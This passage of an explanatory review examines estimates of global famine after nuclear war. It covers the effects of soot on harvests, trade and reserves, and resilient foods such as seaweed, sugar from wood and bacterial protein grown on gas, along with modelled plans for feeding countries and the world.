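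New Zealand depends on grazing animals, so slaughtering them all, the response that helps the United States, would hurt New Zealand. About a million people there would go without food even after a 5 Tg war. Researchers in New Zealand argue that the FAO data greatly understate the country's food supply. Wilson, Prickett and Boyd used other sources to estimate the energy in New Zealand's food exports, and compared it with what its people eat, about 2,080 kilocalories per person per day.

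Ryan Heneghan, one of Xia's co-authors, told Cosmos in *A nuclear war could starve five billion people* that such a famine would be the first time in modern history that the world had too little food for everyone. Australia and New Zealand would probably see an influx of refugees from hungrier countries, according to the study, but its simulations do not add these people to either country's population.

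### What stopping trade does

An end to trade would cause hunger even without a war. On the study's figures, normal harvests in 2010 with no trade would have left 5.2 percent of people, or about 350 million, without food. That is more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg scenario without trade, where people eat some of the feed grain. If trade continues as before, the 5 Tg total drops to 4 million, so the 255 million mostly reflects dependence on imports. Japan accounts for 71 million of the 255 million, and for none if trade continues.

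Trade matters less as the cold gets worse, because exporters have less to sell. Trade lowers the estimated death toll by about a tenth at 37 Tg of soot and by less than 1 percent at 150 Tg.

Continued trade also makes some exporters worse off. If the United States kept exporting at its old rate after a 27 Tg war, 45 million Americans would go without food, whereas none would if it stopped. A government that puts its own population first therefore has good reason to ban exports, even though this would cause people in importing countries to starve.

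Xia and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the whole world shared its food equally. After a 5 Tg war there would be enough for everyone with no other change. After a 27 Tg war there would be enough if households wasted nothing, and after a 47 Tg war if people also ate all of the feed grain. After a 150 Tg war there wouldn't be enough however people divided it. The 47 Tg harvest could leave 2.5 billion people without food or, in principle, nobody, depending on how it was used and shared. Equal sharing on that scale is very unlikely during a famine, but the range shows how much the death toll depends on politics.

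### Reserves and the first year

Stored grain would delay a famine, and how long the grain lasts depends on the size of the war. In *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (2020), Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues tracked maize and wheat reserves year by year after a simulated 5 Tg war. In their trade model, a country with a poor harvest first draws on its reserves, then imports more or exports less, and finally eats less. The model leaves out India and Pakistan.

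The world's reserves start at 20 percent of a year's use, enough for 2.4 months. They cover most of the first year's loss, so global use of the two grains falls by only 1.2 percent, but reserves drop to 11 percent of a year's use. By the fourth year, reserves are at 0.4 percent, 132 of 153 countries have run out, and use has fallen by 13 percent.

Poor importers bear most of the shortage. In the fourth year, the supply of wheat falls by 92 percent in Somalia and 75 percent in Rwanda. Supplies of maize and wheat fall by less than 3 percent in the United States, Brazil and Argentina because these countries keep what they used to export, although the American harvest shrinks considerably. Jägermeyr and colleagues did not estimate deaths, which they thought would require a closer look at local economies, nutrition and access to food.

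These results suggest that assuming stores are empty after one year is too pessimistic for a small war, when a 20 percent reserve (2.4 months of grain) could make up a 10 percent loss for about two years. The assumption is roughly right after a 150 Tg war, because once four-fifths of the harvest is gone, the same reserve would cover only a quarter of one year's shortage. Xia and colleagues say that stored food would help much in the second year only if governments or markets rationed it from the start. A war in December instead of May would delay the same shortage by about a year.

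### Other crop models

The harvest losses in the 2022 study come from a single crop model. Jägermeyr and colleagues provide a better test for 5 Tg because they used six. They applied the changes from two sets of climate simulations, with three runs in each, to 29 years of observed weather. Calorie production from the four main crops fell by an average of 11 percent over the first five years, with a peak loss of 12 percent in the fourth. By comparison, production in the worst year on record, 2012, was 4.6 percent below average.

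The six models give similar results for maize and soybeans, which lose 13 and 17 percent. Their estimates of the wheat loss range from 3 to 30 percent, partly because they treat frost and wheat's need for winter chill differently. For rice, which grows mostly in warm countries, some models show a loss and others a small gain. Cold is the largest single cause of the maize loss, but dimmer light and reduced rain together account for slightly more of it.

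Xia's 7 percent is lower than the six-model average, so the choice of crop model did not inflate the global result for 5 Tg. The results for individual countries are less certain. Russia's maize falls by 48 percent in Jägermeyr's models, while the combined output of its main crops and sea fish rises by 6 percent in Xia's model. Maize is a small part of Russian farming, so these results do not directly contradict each other. But Jägermeyr's group also found losses of 20 to 50 percent for the main crops north of 30°N, which makes the zero for Russia at 5 Tg hard to trust.

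For larger wars, the best comparison is *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, a 2025 Pennsylvania State University study by Shi, Montes and colleagues. It simulated maize at 38,572 locations, according to ScienceAlert's *A nuclear winter could destroy much of the world's food supply*. Unlike Xia's model, theirs switches to faster-ripening varieties where the season is colder and includes damage from ultraviolet light.

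Simulated annual maize production fell by 7 percent with 5 Tg of soot and by 80 percent with 150 Tg, and took 7 to 12 years to recover. In *Simulating the unthinkable*, a university release carried by PreventionWeb, Yuning Shi said that even the 7 percent loss would severely affect the world's food system and economy.

The 80 percent loss is the more informative result because the model already includes farmers switching to a maize variety that ripens early. Even that variety needs some warmth, and after a 150 Tg war much of the world's maize land would be too cold for it. If switching varieties saves so little, farmers would have to grow a different crop or move maize somewhere warmer.

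Ultraviolet damage peaked six to eight years after the war and increased the loss. Gizmodo's *Nuclear winter would be even worse than we thought* puts the worst-case loss at 87 percent, apparently including this damage. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a review of the research, suggests that the effect matters mainly in the most severe scenarios. Because the damage comes so late, it would slow the recovery more than deepen the first famine.

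The Penn State and Rutgers results agree, but they are not fully independent. Xia and Charles Bardeen, who ran the climate simulations for the 2022 study, also co-wrote the maize study. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* calls for other groups to reproduce the climate results with their own models. That would now be more useful than running another crop model on the same simulated weather.

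### Which way the assumptions push

Several of Xia's assumptions make the death count too high:

- Countries stop trading food completely.
- Farmers do not plant hardier crops, build greenhouses or move their fields to warmer places.
- Nobody produces food by methods that need little sunlight.
- No stored food is left after the first year.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The simulated farms have as much fuel, fertiliser and machinery as before the war, and irrigation water never runs short. The crop model leaves out killing frosts, ultraviolet light and the loss of pollinating insects. No fallout reaches the fields. Each country distributes its food without theft, fighting or breakdowns in transport. The count also ends after two years, although the harvest after a 150 Tg war is worst in the third and fourth years.

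Which group of assumptions matters more probably depends on the war. After a war in South Asia, farms in Iowa or Ukraine would still have diesel, fertiliser and working roads, so the assumptions that raise the count would matter most, and a total of 255 million deaths for 5 Tg of soot looks much too high. A war between the United States and Russia would wreck refineries, ports and chemical plants in countries that grow much of the world's grain. With 150 Tg of soot, five billion deaths could be an underestimate, unless people could produce food without normal harvests.

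### The disputed soot and the passive society

Critics of the headline figures doubt that the wars would produce so much soot. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, compares Xia's totals with the lower Los Alamos estimate. If Los Alamos is right about the smoke, a regional war would cause little or no climate-driven famine.

Xia and colleagues reply that smoke from the Canadian and Australian wildfires rose in sunlight as their model predicts. That does not settle how much soot a war would produce. Their stronger reply is that the six scenarios are illustrations, and that many different wars could produce the same amounts of soot. But the abstract attaches the death totals to named wars, so readers could understandably take them as forecasts.

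The other criticism is that people would adapt as food ran short. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which researches food for such emergencies, argues that adaptation and trade could reduce the famine considerably. Xia has acknowledged in Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* that the study makes many assumptions and simplifies how the world food system would respond.

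The 2022 paper names mushrooms, seaweed, microbial protein and sugar from wood as foods that could save lives. It calls for more research on them but leaves them out of its baseline because making all these changes in time for the second year would be difficult. That is a fair reason, but a baseline in which people adapt by doing little more than eating animal feed is a poor prediction of what a rich country with years of preparation would do.

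The two criticisms are cumulative. At Toon's soot rates, the National Academies' US–Russia and US–China wars would each produce roughly 25 Tg of soot. By interpolation in Xia's tables, that amount would leave about 1.3 billion people without food, a quarter of the usual headline figure, even with no trade and little adaptation. China would lack food for about half of its population. The United States would still have enough for everyone if people ate half of the feed grain and the war left its farms, fuel supplies and railways intact.

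## Foods that could be produced with little sunlight

Farming depends on sunlight, so a country darkened by soot would need other sources of food energy or better ways to use the remaining light. People could eat crops now used for animal feed and biofuel, or grow plants that tolerate cold and dim light. They could also make food from wood, natural gas or electricity. Researchers call a food resilient if its production could scale up before stored food runs out, continue throughout the catastrophe and feed a large share of people.

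The field began with *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a 2014 book by the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce. Denkenberger, now at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, has worked on the subject for more than a decade, according to AgScience's *Could Leaves Help Feed Humanity After Disaster?*. He also co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes this kind of preparation. Almost every cost and construction time below comes from ALLFED's researchers, who have an interest in the foods looking practical, but they publish their assumptions in enough detail for others to check their calculations, at least one of which is wrong.

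### Grain that now goes to animals and fuel

The quickest option is for people to eat the crops now used for animal feed and biofuel, which needs no new technology. According to *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, ALLFED's review of the field (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025), animals eat 36 percent of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuel and other non-food uses take another 9 percent. A chicken eats about 8 calories for each calorie of food it provides, and cattle eat more than 30. If people ate all of these crops, a normal harvest would provide them about 70 percent more calories, enough for up to 4 billion more people.

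The United States has an unusually large food reserve in the maize it uses for ethanol. In 2022 the ethanol industry used about 5.2 billion bushels, which contain enough calories for 600 million people. Soybean oil for biodiesel could have fed another 50 million. Biofuels provide only about 5 percent as much energy as the country's petroleum fuels, so giving them up would reduce transport only slightly. The obstacle is the legal mandates for biofuel, which require a fixed volume of fuel whatever the harvest, so a shortage reduces the supply of feed and food first. Legislators could prevent this by adding a waiver in advance for very high food prices.

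Reducing the number of animals is slower, because slaughterhouses and cold stores have little spare capacity. García Martínez and his co-authors think it would be easier to stop breeding than to slaughter all the animals at once. Cattle, sheep and goats could still live on grass and straw, which people can't digest. But most dairy cows in rich countries are Holsteins, bred for a grain-heavy diet, and nobody knows how they would cope with years of wheat straw. If they coped well, their milk could provide about 8.5 percent of the world's calories.

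Diverting grain would help much less after a 150 Tg war, because the cold would destroy most of the feed and ethanol crops too.

### Moving crops and covering them

Potatoes, rapeseed and some beans grow at temperatures between 0 and 15°C, and wheat, barley and sugar beet can also survive frost. Northern farmers grow most of these crops today. After a 150 Tg war, large parts of the tropics would probably stay free of frost during the growing season, so farmers there could switch from maize and rice to potatoes and wheat. In modeling by García Martínez and colleagues, a few relocated crops feed hundreds of millions of people even after a war of that size.

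The first harvest would come after one season, but its size would depend on how much seed reached the new fields. People might have to plant grain they had stored to eat, and millions of farmers would be growing crops they had never grown before. The seed and idle machinery are mostly in different countries from the warm land, so those countries would have to reach a deal during a famine. The United States, Brazil and Argentina could avoid some of this by moving crops within their own borders, but China would have less warm land to move them to.

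Clearing new land would also help. By one estimate in the review, the world could double its cropland in less than a year, mostly by felling young forest on gentle slopes, if it could get enough bulldozers and forestry machines to the right places. No one has field-tested any of these plans. The review suggests starting with trials in growth chambers, or under mesh that dims and cools a plot, to check whether the crop models are right.

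A simple greenhouse, made of plastic film stretched over a wooden frame, traps heat and lets farmers grow crops that would no longer survive the cold in open fields. Growers already had 1.3 million hectares under cover in 2019. An ALLFED study from 2020 estimated that new greenhouses in the tropics could provide about 30 percent of the world's food after the first year. The capacity of plastics factories would be one of the main limits. The greenhouses would add roughly $2.30 to the cost of each kilogram of produce, which is many times the normal price of a kilogram of wheat. The film also blocks some light. After a large war, plants might lack both warmth and light, and it is unclear whether the warmth gained in an unheated greenhouse would make up for the light lost.

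### Seaweed

Seaweed farmers tie young plants to ropes hung between buoys and anchors in sheltered water. The work needs many workers but little training or machinery. Seaweed does not need strong light, and the sea cools less than the land. The best-known model of a 150 Tg war, by Florian Jehn and others, assumes that the red seaweed *Gracilaria* can grow by up to 30 percent a day in ideal conditions. In that model, farms could produce the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's food calories within a year if factories made enough rope.

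The world harvested about 35 million tonnes of seaweed in 2019, but most of that weight was water. A separate cost study in the review finds that producers could supply up to 250 million tonnes of dry seaweed a year at $0.50 per kilogram or less, enough for about 10 percent of calories, and up to three times as much at $1 or less. Drying accounts for about half of the cost. The cheapest places to produce it are near tropical ports, in countries such as Indonesia, Nigeria, India and Peru. Neither the United States nor China is among the leading locations, so both would probably have to import much of their seaweed.

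Most people could not eat as much seaweed as the sea could produce, because it contains so much iodine. The American upper limit for an adult is 1.1 milligrams of iodine a day. On the cost study's figures, a tenth of a person's daily calories comes to almost 90 grams of dry seaweed, which could contain no more than about 12 milligrams of iodine per kilogram to stay within that limit. Most edible species contain more than this, and some kelps contain over a hundred times as much. Boiling and other treatments can remove much of the iodine, but they require more fuel and labour. Digestion also limits how much people can eat, since people in East Asia tend to have gut bacteria that break seaweed down better than other people's do. Much of a very large harvest would therefore have to be fed to animals or turned into fuel, which would free some grain.

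### Sugar from wood and straw

Wood and straw are 40 to 50 percent cellulose, a long chain of glucose units that people lack the enzymes to digest. A factory can turn cellulose into sugars by chopping the material, loosening the fibres with heat and chemicals, and adding enzymes that split the chains. A press then removes the lignin, the tough part of the wood that doesn't turn into sugar. The process needs about 2.7 kilograms of dry wood to make food equivalent to one kilogram of ordinary carbohydrate.

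Throup, García Martínez and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid repurposing of pulp and paper mills, biorefineries, and breweries*, looked for existing factories that could be converted to make sugar. They compared the factories' equipment with that of a model sugar plant and found that a paper mill already has 85 percent of the plant's core equipment by value. Converting an average mill would cost about $57 million, and the mill could then make 110,000 tonnes of sugar a year, enough calories for about half a million people. A new sugar plant would make three times as much but cost $821 million. Sugar from a converted mill would sell for about $0.82 per kilogram, so a full day's calories would cost about $0.43.

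The speed of conversion depends on building around the clock. A normal working week is 40 of the week's 168 hours, so non-stop work would ideally take 24 percent of the usual time. Night shifts are less productive, so Throup's team uses 32 percent, with labour costs 1.47 times as high. This shortens the conversion of a paper mill from 58 weeks to 19. If the world's chemical, power, paper and brewing industries spent their whole annual investment budget of $489 billion on such conversions, sugar production would start after five months and could supply 28 percent of the world's calories after nine.

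That is about as much as people should eat. The US Institute of Medicine recommends getting no more than 25 percent of calories from added sugar, and sugar from wood contains no protein, fat or vitamins.

The conversion times are optimistic in several ways. Throup and colleagues allow four weeks for planning and design, whereas the model plant's engineers expected a year. They treat some of the old equipment as free to reuse, although they concede that it would probably need upgrading. They also assume that governments would relax food hygiene rules, and that lower demand and smaller budgets would roughly offset war damage. They estimate construction times from a curve fitted to the cost of British factories, but cost explained only half of the variation, even after they removed the outliers. Extra shifts also would not speed up delivery of a pump or a boiler from a supplier with a backlog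 of orders.

The team cites General Motors as evidence that factories can change quickly. The US government asked carmakers for aircraft parts in October 1940, and five months later one of the company's divisions was building 350 aircraft engines a month. This shows that a rich, undamaged country can retool fast when it has to, though its engineers were starting from a product that already worked.

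### Protein from natural gas and from hydrogen

Some bacteria live on methane, the main component of natural gas. In a fermentation tank they take in methane, oxygen and ammonia and turn them into more bacteria:

CH₄ + 1.453 O₂ + 0.104 NH₃ → 0.521 cells + 0.479 CO₂ + 1.687 H₂O

A little over half of the carbon ends up in the cells, which are typically about 70 percent protein. The liquid leaving the tank is only 1 to 3 percent cells, so centrifuges remove most of the water before a hot-air dryer turns the rest into powder. A baker could add this powder, called single-cell protein, to bread or pasta like flour. According to Chemistry World, microbes grow so fast that a batch can be ready within days, so building the factory is the slow part.

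Other bacteria can live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. A factory can get the hydrogen by splitting water with electricity or by reacting coal with steam and oxygen. The table compares these two hydrogen routes with the natural gas route for a plant that makes 100,800 tonnes a year. The natural gas figures come from *Methane Single Cell Protein* (García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), and the hydrogen figures come from *Potential of microbial protein from hydrogen for preventing mass starvation* (García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues, 2021).

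| | Natural gas | Hydrogen from electricity | Hydrogen from coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital at normal pace | $329 million | $386–858 million | $602–850 million |
| Capital, building round the clock | $481 million | $563–1,229 million | $879–1,240 million |
| Energy per kilogram of powder | 31–42.5 kWh | 37.8 kWh | 27.4 kWh |
| Electricity supply needed | 48–50 MW | 315 MW | 39 MW |
| Share of the energy that becomes food | 14.6–20% | 16.5–19.4% | 22.1% |

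The lower figure for hydrogen from electricity includes the energy for capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the higher one assumes free carbon dioxide from a factory chimney.

Natural gas is the better choice for a country that has it, because the plant is cheaper and needs a sixth as much electricity. Enough gas is available at this scale, since oil and gas companies burn off or vent about 150 billion cubic metres a year. Powder from gas would sell for $3 to $5 per kilogram, or $1.19 to $2.03 for a full day's calories. The main drawback is the risk of explosion from mixing methane with oxygen.

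Hydrogen is attractive where electricity is plentiful and doesn't come from solar panels, which would produce little under the smoke. Wageningen University & Research's *Hydrogen gas fermentation as the future protein source* lists several unsolved problems: getting enough gas into the liquid, safety, energy use and scaling up. Hydrogen dissolves poorly in water, so the bacteria in a large tank can run short of it. A single plant of this size would also have needed an electrolyser more than 30 times as large as the one at Shell's Rheinland refinery, which the hydrogen study used as its reference.

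The hydrogen study names platinum for electrolysers as a serious constraint. It puts the requirement for feeding the world this way at nearly 600,000 tonnes, almost nine times the known reserves. This appears to be a unit error. The study's assumptions of $8 of catalyst per kilowatt and a platinum price of $1,500 per ounce give about 600 tonnes, or three years of current production. Platinum would slow a global programme but wouldn't rule it out, and a single country would need far less.

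### A tenth of America's calories from gas

Suppose the United States, with about 340 million people, wanted to get 10 percent of its calories from natural gas.

1. A person needs about 2,100 kilocalories a day, so a tenth is 210. The powder has about 5.3 kilocalories per gram, which makes 40 grams per person per day, or 45 grams to allow for waste.
2. For the whole population, that is about 5.5 million tonnes a year.
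3. At 100,800 tonnes each, the country needs 55 plants.
4. They would cost $18 billion at the normal pace and $26 billion if crews built them around the clock.
5. Each year they would use 15 to 18 billion cubic metres of gas, including fuel for the dryers, and about 0.8 million tonnes of ammonia. They would also need 2.7 gigawatts of electricity.

The schedule below assumes that construction of all 55 plants starts at the same time. García Martínez and colleagues expect a new plant to run at half capacity for an initial period equal to a quarter of the normal construction time.

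| | Normal pace | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Construction | 87 weeks | 27 weeks |
| First food, at half capacity | week 91 | week 31 |
| Full output | about week 113 | about week 53 |

For China, with 1.4 billion people, the same share would take about 226 plants and $109 billion at the faster pace.

Fermenters, centrifuges and large dryers would be harder to get than money, because 55 sites would order them in the same month and few companies make them. The $26 billion needed for the United States is about 5 percent of what the chemical, power, paper and related industries invest worldwide each year. The four weeks allowed for planning are also doubtful. If design took a year, as it usually does, the first food would come in week 79 even with crews working day and night. ALLFED's researchers expect world food stocks to last three to six months, so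 even the faster schedule leaves a gap that only stored food, diverted feed or imports could fill.

Production plants built before the war would therefore be much more useful than plans for new ones. Each could supply all the calories for up to 620,000 people, or the minimum protein for 2.6 million. Companies could use them to make fish feed in peacetime, then switch to human food by adding one processing step.

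That step removes nucleic acids, the molecules that carry genetic information. Bacteria contain so much of them that eating a lot of the powder can cause gout and kidney stones. If untreated powder is 9 percent nucleic acid, 234 kilocalories of it contain 4 grams, the safe daily limit for an adult. A tenth of a person's diet is 210 kilocalories, so a government that shared the powder out evenly to supply that much could just about skip the treatment. To provide larger portions, it would need to heat the cells briefly to 60–70°C, which activates enzymes that break down the nucleic acids.

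### How much energy a day's food takes

The 2,100 kilocalories that a person eats in a day equal 2.4 kilowatt-hours. If 14.6 to 20 percent of the energy in the gas, heat and electricity ends up as food, a day's food takes 12 to 17 kilowatt-hours. Food made with hydrogen produced by electricity and carbon dioxide captured from the air takes about 15 kilowatt-hours, 11 of which must be electricity. This requires a steady 450 watts of electricity per person, more than the roughly 330 watts that these studies give as the world average for all uses. Supplying a tenth of America's calories from hydrogen would take about 17 gigawatts, the output of about 17 large nuclear reactors, compared with less than 3 gigawatts for natural gas.

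These efficiencies are calculations for factories that nobody has built at full size. In *Power-to-food* (García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues, 2025), ALLFED's researchers compare twelve ways to make food from carbon dioxide and give hydrogen bacteria and synthetic fat an efficiency of "10%+". At exactly 10 percent, one person's food for a day would take 24 kilowatt-hours, so 12 to 24 is a sensible planning range for the best methods. Most of the others are far less efficient. Growing algae under lamps turns only about 2 percent of the electricity into food, so it would take about 120 kilowatt-hours a day for each person.

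### Mushrooms and leaves

Mushrooms can grow in the dark on dead wood, but they are mostly water, so they provide few calories. The world grew 44 million tonnes of them in 2021, enough to cover only 0.2 percent of its calorie needs, and growing them takes a lot of labour and energy per calorie. Their best use may be as a source of vitamin D, which they produce under ultraviolet light.

People can extract protein from leaves by grinding them, pressing out the juice and heating it until the protein clots. Small factories in Europe make animal feed and food ingredients this way. The product tastes bitter and grassy, and some leaves are unsafe. An early screening of red maple leaves found at least eight toxic chemicals. Crops such as alfalfa and clover are therefore a better source than the forests that a nuclear winter would kill.

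*Global potential of integrated biorefineries for leaf protein and sugar* (Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2026) models factories that extract protein from alfalfa and clover and turn the remaining fibre into sugar. Its results are more hopeful about leaves than those of the earlier work. Such factories could meet about 5 percent of the world's calorie needs in one year, and factories that make only leaf protein could meet the world's protein needs within two years, at a retail cost of $1 to $2 per person per day. In an extreme nuclear winter, however, farmers would first have to grow several times as much alfalfa and clover as they do now, in worse weather and in competition with food crops.

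### Whether people could stay healthy

None of these foods makes a healthy diet alone, but they complement each other fairly well. An adult needs about 60 grams of protein a day, and roughly 92 grams of bacterial powder would supply it, along with 23 percent of the day's calories. That much powder would provide only a quarter of the minimum fat. The rest could come from rapeseed, soybeans or synthetic fat, which chemists can make from the paraffin in crude oil. If sugar is at its ceiling of 25 percent of calories and fat is at its minimum, the powder, sugar and fat together provide about 60 percent of calories. The remainder has to come from potatoes, grain or seaweed, or from larger helpings of protein and fat. A country relying on factories alone could probably keep its people alive, but it would do better with even a poor harvest.

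Pham, García Martínez and colleagues (2022), in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, designed diets for three successive periods after a catastrophe. For each period they tested an optimistic case and a pessimistic one in which an important food was missing: stored staples in the first, seaweed in the second and greenhouse crops in the third. The diets met most nutritional needs, including protein, but some were short of vitamins D, E and K. The team concluded that life-threatening deficiencies could be avoided if governments prepared and responded well.

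Supplements could fill many of the gaps, and the study compares what the world's population needs in a year with what factories produce.

| Vitamin | Yearly need (tonnes) | Industrial output (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| B6 | 4,800 | 2,500 |
| C | 240,900 | 220,000 |
| E | 43,800 | up to 42,600 |
| B1 | 3,400 | 4,000 |
| B12 | 12 | 15 |
| D | 44 | 97 |
| A | 2,000 | 7,500 |

Existing factories could nearly meet the full requirement for most of these vitamins, even if food supplied none. About 10 milligrams of vitamin C a day prevents scurvy, an eighth of the recommended amount. Either estimate of output, including the 2025 review's figure of only 140,000 tonnes, would cover that if governments distributed the vitamin, even with fresh fruit and vegetables scarce. Vitamin D is less secure than the table suggests, because manufacturers make it from the grease in sheep's wool and would still need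 a supply of wool.

Poor countries would have a harder time. Asal, García Martínez and colleagues (2025) modelled the cheapest diets for low-income regions and found shortages of calcium, iodine and vitamin B12. They recommend adding the missing nutrients to staple foods. A little seaweed would give people who live far from the coast enough iodine, but larger amounts would give them too much.

### What exists and what is only modelled

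The foods differ a great deal in how much experience producers have with them.

| Food | Commercial production | Only modelled so far |
|---|---|---|
| Seaweed | 35 million tonnes (wet) in 2019, mostly in Asia | Large new farms in the tropics within a year |
| Greenhouse crops | 1.3 million hectares in 2019 | Mass building with plastic film in dim, cold weather |
| Sugar from wood and straw | Fuel plants with a capacity of 1.4 billion litres in 2020; a few makers of edible sugar | Converting a paper mill to make food |
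| Protein from natural gas | Plants of 10,000–20,000 tonnes a year, mainly for animal feed | Dozens of 100,000-tonne sites built in 27 weeks |
| Protein from hydrogen | Start-ups developing food-grade powder | Any plant of 100,000 tonnes |

The fuel plants could make roughly 2 million tonnes of sugar a year, a little over 0.1 percent of the world's calorie needs. Single-cell protein has been sold in supermarkets for years as Quorn, which is available in more than 20 countries according to ALLFED's *High tech solutions*. But Quorn is made from a fungus that feeds on sugar, so producing it uses up food that people could eat directly. Quorn is good evidence that microbial protein can be safe and that people will accept it, though bacteria grown on gas still need their own long-term studies in humans.

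Independent checks on the construction speeds are hard to find, and the closest is the record of industries that tried to grow fast in peacetime. In 2012, forecasters expected the capacity for fuel from wood and straw to reach 40 billion litres by 2020, almost 30 times what companies actually had. Low oil prices explain part of the shortfall, and a famine would provide a much stronger motive. Still, the paper mills would have to adopt the same basic technology in 19 weeks.

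ALLFED's own estimates have also become less optimistic as its researchers added detail. The 2014 book suggested that bacteria fed on natural gas could supply all the world's calories after about six months. The 2022 study estimated that this would take ten years with the investment budget of related industries, or just over a year if the entire construction industry joined in. It recommends using gas only for protein, which would take 2.5 to 4.5 years to meet the world's protein needs. The early estimate for sugar from wood was all of the world's calories after one year, and the later one was 28 percent after nine months.

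The researchers acknowledge that people may not manage to do all that is possible. Jehn, who led the seaweed study, wrote in *Resilient foods* (2024) that it is "still quite unclear how feasible this is". He suggests copying Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced Covid vaccines faster than almost anyone expected by paying for several candidates at once. Baum, Denkenberger and Pearce warned in *Alternative Foods as a Solution to Global Food Supply Catastrophes* (2016) that scaling up would use up natural resources and require difficult social coordination.

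The chemistry and biology behind these foods are sound, and companies already sell most of them in some form. The build-up times are best-case figures, and a country that had made no preparations before the war should probably expect to take at least twice as long. The cheapest way to shorten these times is to do the slow parts in advance, by designing the factories, converting one paper mill as a trial, and storing seed and rope.

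## Whether these foods could feed a country or the world

In principle, the world could produce enough food for everyone even after a 150 Tg war, if countries kept trading and expanded resilient foods quickly. If every country had to feed itself, nearly a third of the world's people would still go without. These results come from Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*. Their model covers little beyond the food system, but a country's prospects would also depend on the condition of its industry, suppliers and government.

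### The best possible plan

Rivers and colleagues took the harvest losses from Xia's study and planned food use for the first 120 months after the war. They used linear optimisation to find the plan that would feed the most people in the worst month, at 2,100 kilocalories a day each. The plans differ in when people eat stored grain, when farmers slaughter animals and how long seaweed grows before harvest. All of them must stay within the amounts that fields, herds, fisheries and factories can supply each month.

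The team ran the calculation separately for each country, to represent an end to food trade, and once for the whole world as a single country. The table gives the share of people with enough food in the worst month. Each row adds a measure to those above it.

| Measures | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | below 52% |
| Less waste; feed and biofuel end within a year | 29% | 52% |
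| Stored food rationed over several years | 37% | – |
| People fed before animals and biofuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

The study charts the result for trade with no adaptation but does not give a number. The share must be lower than the 52 percent that trade and the first savings achieve together.

Without trade, most of the gain comes from measures that need no new technology. Cutting waste, rationing stored food and diverting grain from animals and biofuel raise the share from 15 to 51 percent, and all the resilient foods together add only 17 points. With trade, resilient foods add 40 points. Trade itself adds 18 points if people only save food and 41 if they also produce resilient foods, the largest gain from any single measure in the study.

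Trade adds so much because the new foods and the hungry people would often be in different places. Tropical coasts could soon produce more seaweed than the people there can eat, while inland countries with frozen fields would have none.

Resilient foods can also arrive too late. Nigeria harvests late in the year and stores little grain, so without trade its shortage would begin in the first six months, before resilient foods could help much.

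### How the assumptions compare with those of the famine estimates

| | Xia and colleagues | Rivers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest losses | Their own crop model | Xia's results |
| Population | 6.7 billion (2010) | 7.7 billion (2020) |
| Daily ration | 1,911 kcal | 2,100 kcal |
| Stored food | Gone after the first year | Can last up to ten years |
| Period that decides who eats | Second year | Worst month in ten years |
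| Resilient foods | None | Five kinds |
| Fuel, fertiliser and machinery | As before the war | As before the war |

The two studies give similar results when people adapt little, with 15 percent fed in one and 19 percent in the other. But both use the same harvest losses, so their agreement is not evidence that harvests would fall that far.

Assumptions about stored food make a large difference. Rivers and colleagues calculate that in May, when the modelled war begins, the world has enough food in storage to meet everyone's minimum needs for a year. This is far more than the 2.4 months of maize and wheat in Jägermeyr's study, partly because the estimate includes rice, sugar and oilseeds. It also counts only what people need to survive and excludes animal feed. Spread evenly over four and a half years, these stores would cover a little over a fifth of those needs.

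Rivers and colleagues call their analysis a best case. No government could ration as precisely as the model does, because the calculation includes every future harvest from the start. In the first winter, officials wouldn't know whether the cold would last three years or eight. The grain would run out in the coldest year if they handed out too much, and people would starve beside full stores if they handed out too little.

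The building programme is also enormous, with 190 million hectares of greenhouses, about 150 times the area growers had under cover in 2019. Seaweed farms expand by 2,100 square kilometres a day, which takes some 70,000 tonnes of rope, about 300 times the 2016 rate of production. The world produces enough plastic for the rope but has too few machines to twist it. In the best case, the food supply exceeds the world's needs by only 9 percentage points. Seaweed can provide up to 10 percent of the diet, so losing it alone could eliminate that margin.

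The evidence for moving crops to warmer places has improved since the study appeared. Rivers and colleagues assumed that the move would raise the coldest year's harvest from 11 percent of normal to 17 percent. In *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025) estimate that relocation could roughly double food production in the worst years. In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) ran the first growth-chamber test of staple crops in nuclear winter conditions. Wheat, rapeseed and potatoes gave usable yields in a simulated tropical climate. In a simulated temperate climate, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, which the crop models don't account for. Harvests outside the tropics may therefore be worse than the models predict.

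### A country that makes its own food

A government that could not count on trade might try to replace farming with factories. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers what would happen if all farming stopped at once and never resumed, a harder case than nuclear winter. Feeding the whole US population would then take about 16 percent of the country's natural gas output and 6 percent of its electricity, and the factories would cost $530 billion, or 1.9 percent of a year's GDP. Multiplying the earlier calculation for a tenth of the American diet by ten gives similar energy figures but only a third to a half of the cost.

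The United States could afford this and has the gas, so the main constraint is time. The study finds that at least some countries might produce enough food before their stores ran out. They might not if the disaster struck when stores were at their lowest for the year.

China could not feed itself from its own gas in this way. By the same calculation, feeding its 1.4 billion people would take 620 to 740 billion cubic metres a year, more than twice what it produces. China could feed the bacteria on hydrogen made from coal, but plants that do this cost roughly twice as much to build as those that use gas. It therefore has more reason than the United States to protect its harvests, food stores and access to foreign food.

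### Who would still have grain to sell

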